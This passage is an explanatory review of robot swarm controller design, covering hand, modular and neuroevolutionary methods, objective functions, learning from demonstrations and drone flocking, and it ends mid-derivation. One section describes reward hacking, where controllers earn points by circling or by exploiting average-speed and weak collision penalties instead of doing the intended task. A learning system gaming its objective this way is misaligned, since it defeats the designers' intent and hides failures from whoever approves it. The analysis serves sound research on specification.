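# Automatic and hand design of robot swarm controllers, and how predictable the results are

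## What a swarm controller is and how it can be designed

A robot swarm is a group of robots that perform a task together without a leader or a central computer. Each robot senses only its immediate surroundings, communicates only with nearby robots and chooses its own actions. The group's behavior results from these local interactions. Researchers have proposed using swarms for space exploration, disaster search and farming. Swarms are attractive largely because no job depends on a single robot, so a mission can continue after a few robots are lost. Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, found no real-world applications yet and cited a forecast that they would come within ten to fifteen years. Most of what researchers know about designing swarms therefore comes from laboratories.

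The controller is the program on each robot that turns its sensor readings into actions. Researchers often call it "control software". In most studies, every robot in the swarm runs an identical copy.

### Why the design is hard

People specify what a swarm should do as a group, such as gather in one place or cover a field. A designer can only write the program that each robot runs, and has to foresee what happens when many robots running it meet. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) attribute the difficulty to these encounters, because which robots meet, and when, depends on chance events in each run. In *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019) conclude that there is in general no way to tell what the individual robots should do to produce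 a desired group behaviour. Ordinary software engineering, which derives the parts from a specification of the whole, therefore doesn't work here. Mathematical methods exist for particular tasks, but Kuckling notes that they depend on specific assumptions and that none applies generally.

A mission from Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, shows the problem on a small scale. Twenty robots have 120 seconds in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 m² with a grey floor. On the floor are a black disc and a white disc, each 0.6 m across, and a lamp stands outside the arena on the side nearer the black disc. The robots have to gather on the black disc. Their score is

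F = Σ N(t), summed from t = 1 to T,

where N(t) is the number of robots on the black disc at time t and T is the end of the mission. With one count every 100 milliseconds, the highest conceivable score is 24,000. The disc covers less than 6% of the floor, so robots spread evenly over the arena would have about one of their number on it at any moment and would score around 1,400.

The goal "gather on the black disc" does not translate directly into instructions for one robot. A robot can detect the colour of the floor only directly beneath it, so it cannot see the disc from across the arena. It can sense the lamp, though, so a designer might have each robot drive towards the light and stop on black. When twenty robots follow this rule, however, the first to arrive may well stop at the edge of the disc and block the rest.

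### The robot, the simulator and the reference model

The gathering mission uses a laboratory setting that recurs throughout this research. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) could pool 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions, because all seven studies used the same robot and simulator.

The robot is the e-puck, a two-wheeled machine 70 mm across and 50 mm high that steers by running its wheels at different speeds. Eight infrared sensors around its body detect obstacles and light, and three sensors under its front measure how light or dark the floor is. An extra circuit board detects other e-pucks up to 0.70 m away and estimates their distance and direction.

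The simulator is ARGoS, a physics-based program written specifically for robot swarms. Its model of the e-puck is based on measurements from real sensors and motors and includes their noise. The accompanying software compiles the same controller code for the real robot, so differences between simulated and real runs do not come from rewritten code. Both tools are still in use. Garzón Ramos and Birattari used them for a simulated robot-herding experiment in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024). During real runs, an overhead camera tracks tags on the robots and a computer calculates the score. The robots never receive this information.

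A reference model sits between the robot and the controller. It is a formal list of the readings that the controller may use and the commands that it may give. The basic reference model for the e-puck is RM1, described by Francesca and colleagues. The robot refreshes all the values in RM1 every 100 milliseconds.

| Variable | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity (8 readings) | 0 to 1 | 0 = no obstacle within 3 cm; 1 = obstacle closer than 1 cm |
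| Light (8 readings) | 0 to 1 | 0 = no light source; 1 = sensor saturated |
| Ground (3 readings) | black, grey, white | shade of the floor under the robot |
| Neighbours | 0 to 20 | number of other e-pucks in range |
| Distance of each neighbour | 0 to 0.70 m | |
| Direction of each neighbour | 0 to 2π radians | angle relative to the robot |
| Left and right wheel speed (output) | −0.16 to 0.16 m/s | the only two things the controller can set |

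A controller under RM1 has no map, no camera and no knowledge of its own position. It also cannot exchange messages, although the hardware would allow it. These restrictions make comparisons between design methods meaningful, since no method can gain an advantage from a sensor that another lacks.

Published versions of the model do not fully agree, so anyone who wants to reproduce a result has to check which speed limit applied. *Reference models for AutoMoDe* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2018, last revised in 2022) gives a top wheel speed of 0.12 m/s for RM1. It also describes variants, including RM1.1, which replaces the separate distances and directions of the neighbours with a single vector. This vector is the sum, over all neighbours, of a vector of length 1/(1 + distance) pointing towards each neighbour, so closer neighbours affect it more.

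### Three routes to a controller

Hand design is still the most common approach. In the protocol of Francesca and colleagues, the designer starts from an empty program that leaves the robot motionless, adds some logic, watches the swarm in simulation, checks the score and tries again. Kuckling judges that such trial and error often gives reasonably good results but takes time and money and depends heavily on the designer's skill. The budget may run out before the score is satisfactory.

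Another approach is to control the robot with an artificial neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that converts sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. An algorithm finds these numbers, usually through neuroevolution. It scores a population of networks in simulation, keeps the best, varies them at random and repeats. EvoStick, a deliberately simple method of this type, produces networks with 24 inputs, two outputs and 50 adjustable numbers. Nobody has to specify what an individual robot should do, because the algorithm is guided by an objective function, a formula that scores the swarm's performance.

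In modular design, an algorithm still builds the controller, but from larger pieces. People write simple behaviours in advance, such as "move towards the light" or "stop", and conditions for switching between them. The algorithm then combines and tunes these pieces to raise the score. AutoMoDe is the best-known family of such methods. Many of its controllers are probabilistic finite state machines, in which each behaviour is a state and some switches between states happen by chance. Other modular methods produce behaviour trees, which the robot evaluates from the root at each step to select an action.

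One state machine in the paper by Francesca and colleagues has two states, "attraction" and "stop". In "attraction", the robot moves towards its neighbours, and it switches to "stop" when the floor turns black. It switches back if the floor is grey, and otherwise with a probability of 0.25 at every control step. On the black disc, a robot therefore stands still for 0.4 seconds on average, moves towards the others for 0.1 seconds, and stands still again.

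A person may fix the structure of a controller and let a search algorithm set a few numerical parameters. Francesca and colleagues concede that hand design and automatic design are hard to separate in such cases.

### When the design ends, and who takes part

Offline design ends before deployment and usually takes place in simulation, where bad candidates cause no damage and the whole arena can be measured. Online design happens while the swarm works, so it can use the real environment, but the robots have to estimate their own performance from what they can sense locally. In the gathering mission, no robot can compute the score because none can count how many others are on the disc.

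In automatic design, an algorithm produces the controller from the stated mission, and nobody intervenes afterwards. In semi-automatic design, a person runs the algorithm, checks the result, changes the settings or the objective function, and runs it again until satisfied. IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory behind AutoMoDe, considers semi-automatic design suitable for a single difficult mission and automatic design suitable for a long series of different missions, where supervising each one would be impractical or too expensive. Birattari and colleagues illustrate the second case with an imaginary gardener who visits several customers a day. Her computers design a controller for each garden while she drives there, and she has no time to test it before she releases the robots. If she had only one garden, they say, she would do better to design the controller by hand or semi-automatically.

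The gardener's case is uncomfortable for someone who has to approve a swarm, because automatic design removes the person who might have noticed something odd in the controller before deployment.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

An approver will want the swarm to be predictable, but "predictable" covers several properties, and a controller can have one without the others.

Predictability may mean that the score transfers from simulation to reality, so that a swarm that scores 15,000 points in ARGoS scores about 15,000 on the laboratory floor. The obstacle is the reality gap, the differences between simulation and the real world that make a controller behave or score differently on real robots. Predictability may also mean that one run looks much like the next, which is repeatability. A third meaning is inspectability, or how far a person can tell from the controller itself what an individual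 robot will do. The fourth is assurability, or how far evidence can justify confidence that the swarm as a whole will stay within stated limits, for instance that no robot ever enters the white disc.

A controller designed in simulation can work on real robots even if people can't understand it by inspecting it. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, a 2016 review by Francesca and Birattari, describes ten aquatic robots whose neural networks were evolved in simulation and then worked well on open water near Lisbon. Yet Kuckling describes neural networks as black boxes, and a reader can tell very little from a network's list of numbers about where a boat will go next.

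*From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017) describes an aggregation controller for the e-puck that uses one sensor with two possible readings. A robot that detects no other robot ahead drives backwards along a circle at 10.88 cm/s, and one that does spins on the spot. A single robot's behaviour is easy to predict, but few people would guess from the rule that a crowd of such robots gathers into a cluster. Gauci and colleagues, who worked with controllers of this kind, searched all 194,481 possible settings in simulation and then ran the best one 30 times on forty real e-pucks.

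Averages can hide a lack of repeatability. Suppose half the runs of the gathering mission score 4,000 points and half score 16,000, both in simulation and on the robots. The average of 10,000 transfers perfectly from simulation to the robots, but no run scores close to it. Conversely, a swarm that jams against the wall in every real run is highly repeatable, even if its simulated score was far off.

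Some limits on a swarm's behaviour can hold even when its controller is unreadable and its score is unreliable. Under RM1 as Francesca and colleagues define it, no controller can command a speed above 0.16 m/s, so no robot can drive itself further than about 19 m in 120 seconds, and the arena wall keeps all the robots inside. These limits come from the interface and the wall, so they hold whatever the design method. A good score doesn't guarantee limits of this kind, because the gathering score, for example, counts only the robots on the black disc, and a swarm could do well in every run while two robots sat on the white one.

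Outside the laboratory, no wall encloses the swarm. In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) point out that a deployed swarm will be open to unpredictable interactions with people, animals and other machines, and that trusting it will require ways to monitor, explain and verify what it does. They call this stage of swarm design "a mess", a systems-thinking term for problems too entangled to solve one at a time.

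### Freedom or restriction

Researchers disagree about how much freedom the design algorithm should have. The argument for neural networks is that they can in principle connect any sensor reading to any action, so neuroevolution can address any mission within the robots' physical capabilities without a prior theory of how to do the task. Modules limit the possible controllers from the start, and somebody has to write them. Without a "move towards the light" module, for example, robots in the gathering mission would find the disc only by accident or by following one another. Kuckling observes that if the modules do not suit a mission, the designer must either accept a poor result or develop a new method, and developing a new method amounts to hand design again.

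Those who favour modules see this narrowing as an advantage, arguing that a free search also finds ways to exploit quirks of the simulator that don't exist in the real world. Hasselmann and colleagues (2021) compared neuroevolutionary methods with an AutoMoDe method called Chocolate, using each to design controllers for five missions without adjusting it for any of them. All the methods did well in simulation. On twenty real e-pucks, the neural networks scored only marginally better than robots moving at random, while the performance of Chocolate's controllers dropped much less. The randomly moving robots scored about the same in simulation and reality, which shows that a swarm's performance can be predictable without being useful.

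That is strong evidence against unattended neuroevolution on this robot, and weaker evidence against neural networks in general. The experiment comes from the laboratory that developed AutoMoDe, and it excluded the mission-by-mission adjustments that many users of neural networks would make. The aquatic robots show that evolved networks can work outside simulation, at least where people have divided the mission into sub-tasks beforehand. Chocolate also has both a smaller search space and modules that contain human knowledge about how to drive an e-puck. The comparison varied both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to Chocolate's better results. Hasselmann and colleagues credit the smaller space. If they are right, restricting the training of neural networks in a similar way should close much of the performance gap, and they recommend that researchers try this.

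## Turning a mission into a score the design method can use

Birattari and colleagues treat controller design as an optimisation problem. The design algorithm compares candidates by their scores on the objective function, where higher is better. It has no other information about how well a candidate does what the user wants.

Bozhinoski and Birattari (2022), in *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms*, define a mission as an environment, a swarm and an objective function. The user can describe the environment and the swarm by measuring the arena and counting the robots, but the objective function is a choice, which designers usually make by hand from an informal idea of the task. Bozhinoski and Birattari call this step "discretionary, non-repeatable, and error prone".

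### Two scores worked through

Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023), in *Show me what you want*, used a mission in which 20 e-pucks have 180 seconds to gather in a shelter, a white rectangle with walls on three sides. A lamp outside the arena faces the open side. The score has the same form as in the gathering mission,

F = Σ N(t), summed from t = 1 to T,

except that N(t) now counts the robots inside the shelter. After each time step, the simulator adds the current count to a running total. A robot that enters after 60 seconds and stays adds to the total for 120 seconds, and one that enters after 170 seconds adds to it for only ten. The score therefore rewards speed, although the formula has no separate term for it.

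In another e-puck mission, the robots have to form a connected network that covers as much ground as possible. The score is

F = A(T),

where A(T) is the area covered by the largest connected network at the end of the run. Suppose that each robot covers a disc with a radius of 0.35 m and that two robots count as connected when they are less than 0.25 m apart. The simulator groups the connected robots, picks the largest group and measures the area under its discs, counting overlaps once. One robot covers 0.38 m². In a straight line with gaps of just under 0.25 m, each further robot adds about 0.17 m², so a line of eight covers 1.58 m². If the two robots in the middle drift one centimetre too far apart, the line splits into two groups of four and the score drops to 0.90 m². Scores of this kind can vary widely between runs even when the robots behave almost identically.

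Switching from a sum over time to an end-of-run score can reverse the ranking of swarms. The table shows three invented swarms in the shelter mission, with one count per second.

| Swarm | What the robots do | Sum over time | Count at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four enter after 30 seconds and stay | 600 | 4 |
| B | Six enter after 120 seconds and stay | 360 | 6 |
| C | Six enter after 30 seconds and leave in the last second | 894 | 0 |

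The sum ranks C first and B last, while the final count ranks B first and C last. If the shelter protects robots from a hazard throughout the mission, the sum is the better measure. If a truck collects the robots after three minutes, only the final count matters. Gharbi and colleagues used both types of score for very similar tasks. In their HOMING mission, the score is the number of robots on a black disc at the end, and in their version of the gathering mission it is the sum over the whole run.

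### Scores that give no guidance

Nearly all candidate controllers are bad early in a search. If they all score zero, the algorithm cannot rank them and searches at random. Kuckling calls this problem bootstrapping, and it can easily arise. In a mission from Bozhinoski and Birattari, ten e-pucks have 300 seconds to get past a large obstacle to a white triangle, and the swarm earns a reward only when more than five of them are there. A controller that brings five robots to the triangle therefore scores no better than one that leaves all ten at the start. The AutoMoDe method Chocolate still produced a controller that worked well enough to demonstrate on real robots. Its ready-made behaviours probably helped, since one of them makes a robot drive towards light and the arena contained a lamp.

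A score can also lead the search to a mediocre solution that is easy to find, which Kuckling calls deception. In the shelter mission, the rule "stop on white" quickly earns some points even if the first robots to arrive block the entrance. A better rule would keep them moving until they reach the back wall. But early versions of that rule may send robots straight out again and score lower than "stop on white", so the algorithm discards those versions.

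Designers usually respond by adding hints to the score, such as points for every robot that gets closer to the shelter. Kuckling objects that the result then depends on the expertise of whoever writes the hints. Another approach, novelty search, avoids the problem by rewarding behaviour unlike anything found before.

### Scores that prescribe the method

Hints describe how to do a task, and an algorithm may earn the points for the hints without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. Kraus and Kuckling (2026) warn of it in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, and their own experiments contain a mild case.

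The experiments used three simulated TurtleBot 4 robots, a wheeled model common in research, in an empty 4 m by 4 m arena. In the mission FULL SPEED, the robots had to move as fast as possible, and the score was their average forward speed. In the human demonstrations, the robots drove straight until they met a wall, turned on the spot and drove on. Turning on the spot lowered the score because the forward speed was then zero. Robots with controllers trained on the score by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, usually drove in tight circles instead, so they rarely had to stop. In the simplified robot model, the top speed is 0.31 m/s and the top turning rate is 1.9 radians per second. A robot at both limits earns the maximum score while staying on a circle about 33 cm across.

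Kraus and Kuckling don't call this reward hacking, and the robots did what the mission required. It would become exploitation if a designer had chosen speed as a convenient substitute for something else, such as patrolling the whole arena, because the robots would then get an excellent score for a worthless patrol.

Scoring an average leaves a similar loophole. In CONTROLLED SPEED, the robots should move at a constant 0.1 m/s, but the score depends only on the swarm's average speed. One robot driving at 0.3 m/s while the other two stand still would earn a perfect score. The formula also lacks a minus sign, so an algorithm that maximised it as printed would favour the wrong speed. This is presumably a misprint, because Kraus and Kuckling treat deviations as penalties when they discuss the results. Anyone who has to approve a controller should nevertheless check the formula in the code that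 ran.

### Requirements left out

In "coverage with forbidden areas", another mission used by Gharbi and colleagues, 20 robots have to spread through the arena while avoiding three black discs. The score is

F = 250 − E[d(T)],

where d(T) is the distance at the end of the run from a point in the arena to the nearest robot that is not on a black disc, E is the average over all points, and 250 is the largest value that this average could take. A robot that ends the run on a black disc doesn't count towards coverage, and the formula contains no other penalty. The robots can cross the discs as often as they like for 179 seconds at no cost, which few people would guess from the mission's name.

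If a requirement is never stated, the design algorithm cannot optimise for it and experimenters cannot check it. For example, if the shortest route to a good final position crosses a disc, going round it does not improve the score, so the algorithm may produce a swarm that crosses it. Experimenters who record only the score during tests will miss these crossings, because the score contains no information about them. Bozhinoski and Birattari go further and argue that without explicit requirements, it is impossible to tell whether a swarm has performed its mission successfully.

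### Several criteria at once

The obvious repair is to add the missing requirement to the score. In the gathering mission, where robots should be on the black disc, a designer who wants to keep them off the white disc could use

F = Σ [N(t) − w · W(t)],

where W(t) is the number of robots on the white disc and w is a weight. If w is 1, a controller gains by putting two more robots on black at the cost of one on white. With w at 100, the trade rarely pays, but the search may favour timid controllers that keep the robots away from both discs. Whatever the weight, the formula sets a price on violations and does not forbid them.

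Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic design of robot swarms under concurrent design criteria*, studied missions with two criteria, in which a single controller had to do well at two tasks in sequence. They tested several ways of merging the two scores into one number. An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, controller X scores 0.9 and 0.2, and controller Y scores 0.5 on both.

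- A weighted sum with equal weights gives X 0.55 and Y 0.50, so X wins.
- The hypervolume, which for a single controller is the area of the rectangle between its scores and zero, gives X 0.18 and Y 0.25, so Y wins.
- The l2-norm is a straight-line distance. Measured from zero, it favours X (0.92 against 0.71). Measured from the perfect result of 1 and 1, it favours Y, which is closer (0.71 against 0.81).

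Garzón Ramos and colleagues also built a method called Mandarina that does not merge the scores. It assembles controllers from modules and chooses among them with an algorithm called Iterated F-Race. The algorithm repeatedly runs candidate controllers from the same starting situations, ranks them, discards those that are significantly worse and generates new candidates similar to the survivors. Because it compares ranks, nobody has to decide how many points in one task are worth a point in the other.

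According to *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions* (Advanced Science News, 2024), Mandarina outperformed all the methods it was compared with on 15 missions with a swarm of 20 e-pucks. The comparison included modular and neuroevolutionary methods, and Garzón Ramos and colleagues report that modular methods did best, particularly without merging.

This is good evidence for keeping criteria separate when a swarm has two tasks. Separate scores also let an approver see that a controller is good at one task and poor at the other. The evidence is less informative about hard limits, because both criteria were tasks to perform as well as possible, not rules the robots must never break. For a hard limit, the useful figure is the number of violations, which must be zero. Somebody also has to anticipate the violation. Kuckling makes this point about secondary objectives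 in general, since a designer can only write one against an undesired behaviour they already know about.

### A formal mission language

Bozhinoski and Birattari tried to make the specification more systematic. Their Swarm Mission Language (SML) is a restricted form of English in which the user specifies the arena and its contents, the number and type of robots, the kind of mission, its duration, and the rewards and penalties. One example describes a hexagonal arena with 1 m sides, a black patch with a 25 cm radius in the centre, 15 e-pucks, a 360-second limit and a reward for each robot on the patch.

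Software then checks the description. It reports an error if the arena, the swarm or the objective is missing, or if, for example, a circle has a radius but no centre. It then generates the files that the ARGoS simulator needs, including the program that calculates the score. Chocolate uses these files to design a controller, with up to 200,000 simulation runs. Bozhinoski and Birattari ran this process ten times for each of three missions and put each mission's best controller on real e-pucks.

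The general scheme behind SML allows strict limits. It includes an "absence" pattern for things that must not happen, time frames such as "globally", and events such as a collision or a robot being in a region. "No robot is ever on the white disc" would fit this scheme. The working version is much narrower and can only give rewards and penalties according to which robots or objects are in which region. The rule about the white disc would therefore again become a penalty that rewards could outweigh, and collisions could not affect the score. Bozhinoski and Birattari leave a separate safety part of the language to future work, along with a study of whether people find SML easy to use.

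SML helps predictability mostly by providing a written record. Two people can read the same specification, find a missing rule and generate the same simulation from it. The software can detect a circle without a centre, but it cannot detect that the user forgot to mention the white disc. Users who describe a mission to a language model in ordinary language can omit it just as easily.

### Learning the score from demonstrations

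Some missions are easier to show than to put into a formula. In Demo-Cho, a method by Gharbi and colleagues, the user places the robots where they should be at the end of the mission. Five such arrangements replace the objective function. Demo-Cho then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the search is for behaviour that earns it.

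Demo-Cho first turns a picture into numbers. For every robot, it measures the distance x to each coloured region and to the nearest other robot, and converts it into

φ = 10^(−2x/d),

where d is the diameter of the arena. The value is 1 at the region itself, 0.1 half an arena away and 0.01 a full arena away. If a wall blocks the straight path to a region, the value is 0. Since the robots are interchangeable, Demo-Cho sorts the values from the nearest robot to the farthest. With 20 robots, one region and the distances between neighbours, it describes a picture with 40 numbers. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the method has to find the weights:

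1. It starts with a random controller and records where the robots end up.
2. A support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two groups of examples, finds weights that distinguish the user's pictures from the results so far.
3. Chocolate designs a controller that scores as high as possible with these weights.
4. The method adds the new final positions to the results and returns to step 2, for 50 rounds in all.

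Gharbi and colleagues tested Demo-Cho on four missions that already had objective functions, which they hid from the method and used only to score the results. In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well as Chocolate and EvoStick, which had access to the objective functions. All three methods performed worse on real e-pucks, where Demo-Cho matched Chocolate on all four missions and beat EvoStick on the gathering mission. Demo-Cho needed 500,000 simulation runs per design, compared with 10,000 for each of the others.

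The learned weights can be inspected, and some are surprising. For coverage with forbidden areas, the highest weights were on the robot closest to each black disc, so the learned score rewarded having a robot near every area the swarm was supposed to avoid. The swarms still performed satisfactorily, apart from two outliers. In the shelter mission, the largest weight was on the sixth-farthest robot from the shelter. Gharbi and colleagues suggest this is because five robots commonly remain outside. That explanation doesn't fit the dimensions they give, since a walled rectangle of 25 by 15 cm fits about eight e-pucks at most, not fifteen.

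A picture of final positions also doesn't show how the robots got there. A user who shows 20 robots standing clear of the black discs has no way to show that the robots must never cross one. Kraus and Kuckling note that a later method by Szpirer and colleagues (2024) also relies on final positions. It combines inverse reinforcement learning with multi-criteria optimisation for sequences of missions. This avoids choosing a formula for each task, but still doesn't specify the paths the robots take.

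### SwarmGAIL and demonstrations of movement

Demonstrating a whole run is harder, because one person cannot steer every robot at once. Many researchers therefore take their demonstrations from an existing controller, but Kraus and Kuckling point out that anyone who already has a working controller has no need to imitate it. Their system, SwarmGAIL, lets a person direct a simulated swarm by clicking on robots and giving commands such as "stop", "come" and "leave", or by placing zones that trigger a command when a robot enters.

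SwarmGAIL trains two neural networks against each other. One is the controller, which every robot runs using its own sensor readings. The other is a discriminator, which learns to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from the controller's. Its inputs are the actions and 23 numbers that describe the swarm as a whole, including the average speed, the robots' distance from the centre of the group and the time since a robot last visited each part of the arena. The controller receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a demonstration, so the discriminator replaces the objective function.

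For each of six missions, Kraus and Kuckling trained ten controllers, five on demonstrations by a person and five on demonstrations by other controllers, which had been trained with PPO on a conventional score. They judged the results in simulation by the same score.

| Mission | Conventional score | Imitating a person | Imitating a PPO controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING STILL | Low average speed | Matched the demonstrations | Matched the demonstrations |
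| FULL SPEED | High average speed | Beat the demonstrations | Matched the demonstrations |
| CONTROLLED SPEED | Average speed near 0.1 m/s | Apparently worse than before training | Apparently worse than before training |
| AGGREGATION | Small distance to the group's centre | Improved, but fell short | Imitated well |
| DISPERSION | Large distance to the group's centre | Improved slightly | Improved slightly |
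| FORAGING | 10 points per item picked up or delivered | Scored only by accident | Scored only by accident |

Kraus and Kuckling conclude that SwarmGAIL learned meaningful behaviour, with scores similar to the demonstrations, in every mission except CONTROLLED SPEED and FORAGING. This overstates the results for DISPERSION, where the gains were small, and for AGGREGATION with human demonstrations. In AGGREGATION, the person gathered the robots quickly and then left them standing, so most of each 51-second demonstration showed a motionless swarm, and the imitating robots mostly stood still too. The person's demonstrations are still clearly valuable in FORAGING, where they usually scored over 150 points while no run of a PPO controller reached 100.

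One of the DISPERSION controllers apparently learned to bring the robots together, the opposite of what the demonstrations showed. Because a discriminator is another neural network, an approver can't read what it rewarded the way they could from Demo-Cho's weights, and has to watch each controller the process produces.

The real-robot tests used three TurtleBot 4s, a smaller 2 m by 4 m arena and one run per controller. Kraus and Kuckling left out FORAGING, partly because the robots lacked the floor sensor it requires. In the other five missions, the behaviour remained recognisable, and the controller that had gathered the robots in simulation also did so on the real robots.

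Scores changed mainly because of collisions. In simulation, Kraus and Kuckling had accepted collisions as part of the behaviour in some missions. To protect the real robots from damage, they added a layer that overrides the controller when it detects a possible collision. It turns the robot on the spot until the way is clear. This layer enforced a limit that the training had left out, and it changed the swarm's behaviour. Robots in AGGREGATION stopped farther apart and those in FULL SPEED slowed down, while CONTROLLED SPEED went better than in simulation. Kraus and Kuckling expect the controllers to transfer well if the simulator includes the protection layer, but they have not yet tested this.

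## Writing a controller by hand and tuning its parameters

In the gathering mission, robots that drive towards the lamp and stop on black can block the edge of the disc for those behind them. A designer who sees this in simulation might decide that robots should drive on for a moment after they reach the disc, and then use trial runs to set how long. A robot that drives too far leaves on the other side. At 0.16 m/s, it crosses the 0.6 m disc in just under four seconds, so she tries a delay of one second before stopping, then two.

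Garzón Ramos and Hauert call the search for rules that produce a particular collective behaviour a "puzzle", which designers expect to solve with enough time, expertise and effort. Some researchers have tried to calculate part of what designers would otherwise learn by watching the swarm. Rate equations, for example, describe how the number of robots doing each thing changes over time. In model checking, software checks whether a mathematical model of the swarm violates stated properties. Francesca and colleagues report that rate equations have been tested on up to ten robots and model checking on up to 20, but note that model checking requires extensive knowledge of the task.

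### A flocking controller in full

Flocking robots travel together without colliding. Computer models of animal groups have long produced this behaviour with three rules: move away from neighbours that are too close, match the velocity of those at a middle distance, and move towards those that are far away. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) adapts these rules into a controller for outdoor quadcopters. It replaces the third rule, attraction, with virtual walls that keep the drones in one area.

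Each drone broadcasts its position and velocity by radio and calculates the velocity it should fly at as a sum:

desired velocity = cruising + repulsion + alignment + walls and obstacles

- Cruising has a fixed size, the flocking speed, and points in the direction in which the drone is already moving.
- For repulsion, the drone adds a velocity of size p(r₀ − r) for each neighbour whose distance r is below r₀. It points straight away from the neighbour.
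- For alignment, the drone compares its velocity with each neighbour's. If the difference u exceeds an allowed difference m, it adds a velocity of size C(u − m) in the direction that reduces the difference.
- At a wall, the drone aligns itself in the same way with an imaginary drone that flies inwards from the nearest point of the wall. Near an obstacle, the imaginary drone flies outwards from the obstacle.

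If the sum exceeds a maximum speed, the drone keeps the direction and flies at the maximum.

The allowed difference m depends on distance, because drones that are far apart have time to brake. It is either a small constant w or the braking value D, whichever is larger, where

D = √(2as − a²/q²).

Here s = r − r₁ is the distance left before a chosen stopping point, a is the preferred deceleration and q is a gain. D is instead qs when 0 < s < a/q², and zero when s ≤ 0. The alignment formula as printed has the opposite direction and would increase the difference between the velocities. This is presumably a misprint, since the formula's stated purpose is to reduce that difference.

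This worked step uses invented settings: a flocking speed of 4 m/s, p = 0.1, r₀ = 20 m, C = 0.5, w = 1 m/s, r₁ = 12 m, a = 1 m/s² and q = 1. A drone far from any wall flies east at 4 m/s. Its only neighbour is 10 m ahead and flies north at 3 m/s, so their velocities differ by 5 m/s.

| Term | East (m/s) | North (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 4.0 | 0 |
| Repulsion: 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1 | −1.0 | 0 |
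| Alignment: 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| Desired velocity | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The drone should therefore slow to 1.8 m/s and turn about 41 degrees to the left. If the neighbour were 30 m away, repulsion would be zero and the allowed difference would be 5.9 m/s, so the drone would keep its current speed and direction. On the real drones, a small onboard computer sends a new desired velocity to the autopilot 20 times a second.

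### Tuning the flock

Once the designer has fixed the speeds and the arena, this controller still has eleven numbers to set. Trying 21 values for each would mean testing about 350 trillion combinations. Vásárhelyi and colleagues instead used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples sets of numbers at random, tests each set in simulation and concentrates the next samples around the best ones.

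They scored each set by multiplying six partial scores between 0 and 1. These covered speed, how well neighbouring drones' velocities matched, collisions between drones, collisions with walls, the size of connected groups, and the number of isolated drones. *Solving drone flocking optimization using NSGA-II and PCA* criticises the single score because some of these aims conflict and their priority can vary with the scenario.

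Each simulation put 100 drones in a 250 m square for ten minutes, with a one-second communication delay. A full search took 15,000 simulations and two to six days on a supercomputer. The best runs scored 0.92 at 4 m/s, 0.87 at 6 m/s and 0.80 at 8 m/s, with no collisions. When Vásárhelyi's team simulated the best settings another 100 times at each speed, the average scores fell to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73 and there were occasional collisions, so the best runs had made the flock look safer than it was.

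The collisions, defined as two drones coming within 3 m of each other, result partly from the score. With the published formula and tolerance, one pair that spends one second that close lowers the score for a ten-minute run by only about 2%. Vásárhelyi and colleagues explain that the penalty has to rise gently, or the algorithm cannot distinguish bad settings from worse ones. The algorithm therefore selects settings that produce a denser flock with a few collisions.

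Before flying the robots, the researchers changed the parameters by hand. They strengthened repulsion and alignment, and made the walls' effect weaker but longer in range. They knew the first two changes would make the flock sparser and its movement more sluggish. Because people intervened after the search, the design was semi-automatic.

Thirty drones then flew at the same altitude for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, at speeds of 4, 6 and 8 m/s, without hitting each other, the virtual walls or the obstacles. Nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80% of each other's messages. The smallest gap between any two drones stayed between about 5 and 15 m. Satellite positioning was off by 2 to 3 m, so a gap of 5 m left little margin. The detailed measurements come from stable flights chosen to show typical patterns, so they show that the controller can work outdoors but not how often it fails.

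Vásárhelyi and colleagues had flown a flock of ten drones by 2014 and spent another four years on simulations, experiments and redesign before this one. The group has since studied traffic, in which each drone has its own destination. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) flew 100 drones with a new algorithm and simulated 2,500.

### A controller with four numbers

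People can search and analyse small controllers more thoroughly than large ones. *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) used the e-puck robot with a single sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The robot has no memory, so any controller is one if-then-else statement with four numbers, the left and right wheel speeds for each of the two sensor readings.

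Gauci and colleagues tried 21 values for each of the four speeds, from full speed backwards to full speed forwards. They simulated every combination 100 times with ten robots, which took over 19 million runs. The score penalised robots for being spread out, and did so more heavily as time passed. The best settings, as fractions of top speed, were −0.7 and −1 when no robot was in view, and 1 and −1 when one was. These speeds produce the reversing and spinning already described.

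In the search, driving straight towards a visible robot performed worse, although a person writing the rule by hand would probably have made the robots do this. Gauci and colleagues take this to illustrate how hard it is to design collective behaviour by hand.

The resulting controller is simple enough for geometry to explain why it works. Take one moving robot and one that stands still. The moving robot reverses around a circle with a radius R of 14.45 cm until its line of sight touches the other robot. It then spins until it has swept past. As it spins, the centre of its circle swings round with it and ends up closer to the other robot. If d is the distance from that centre to the stationary robot before the spin and d′ the distance afterwards, then

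d′² = d² − 4Rr,

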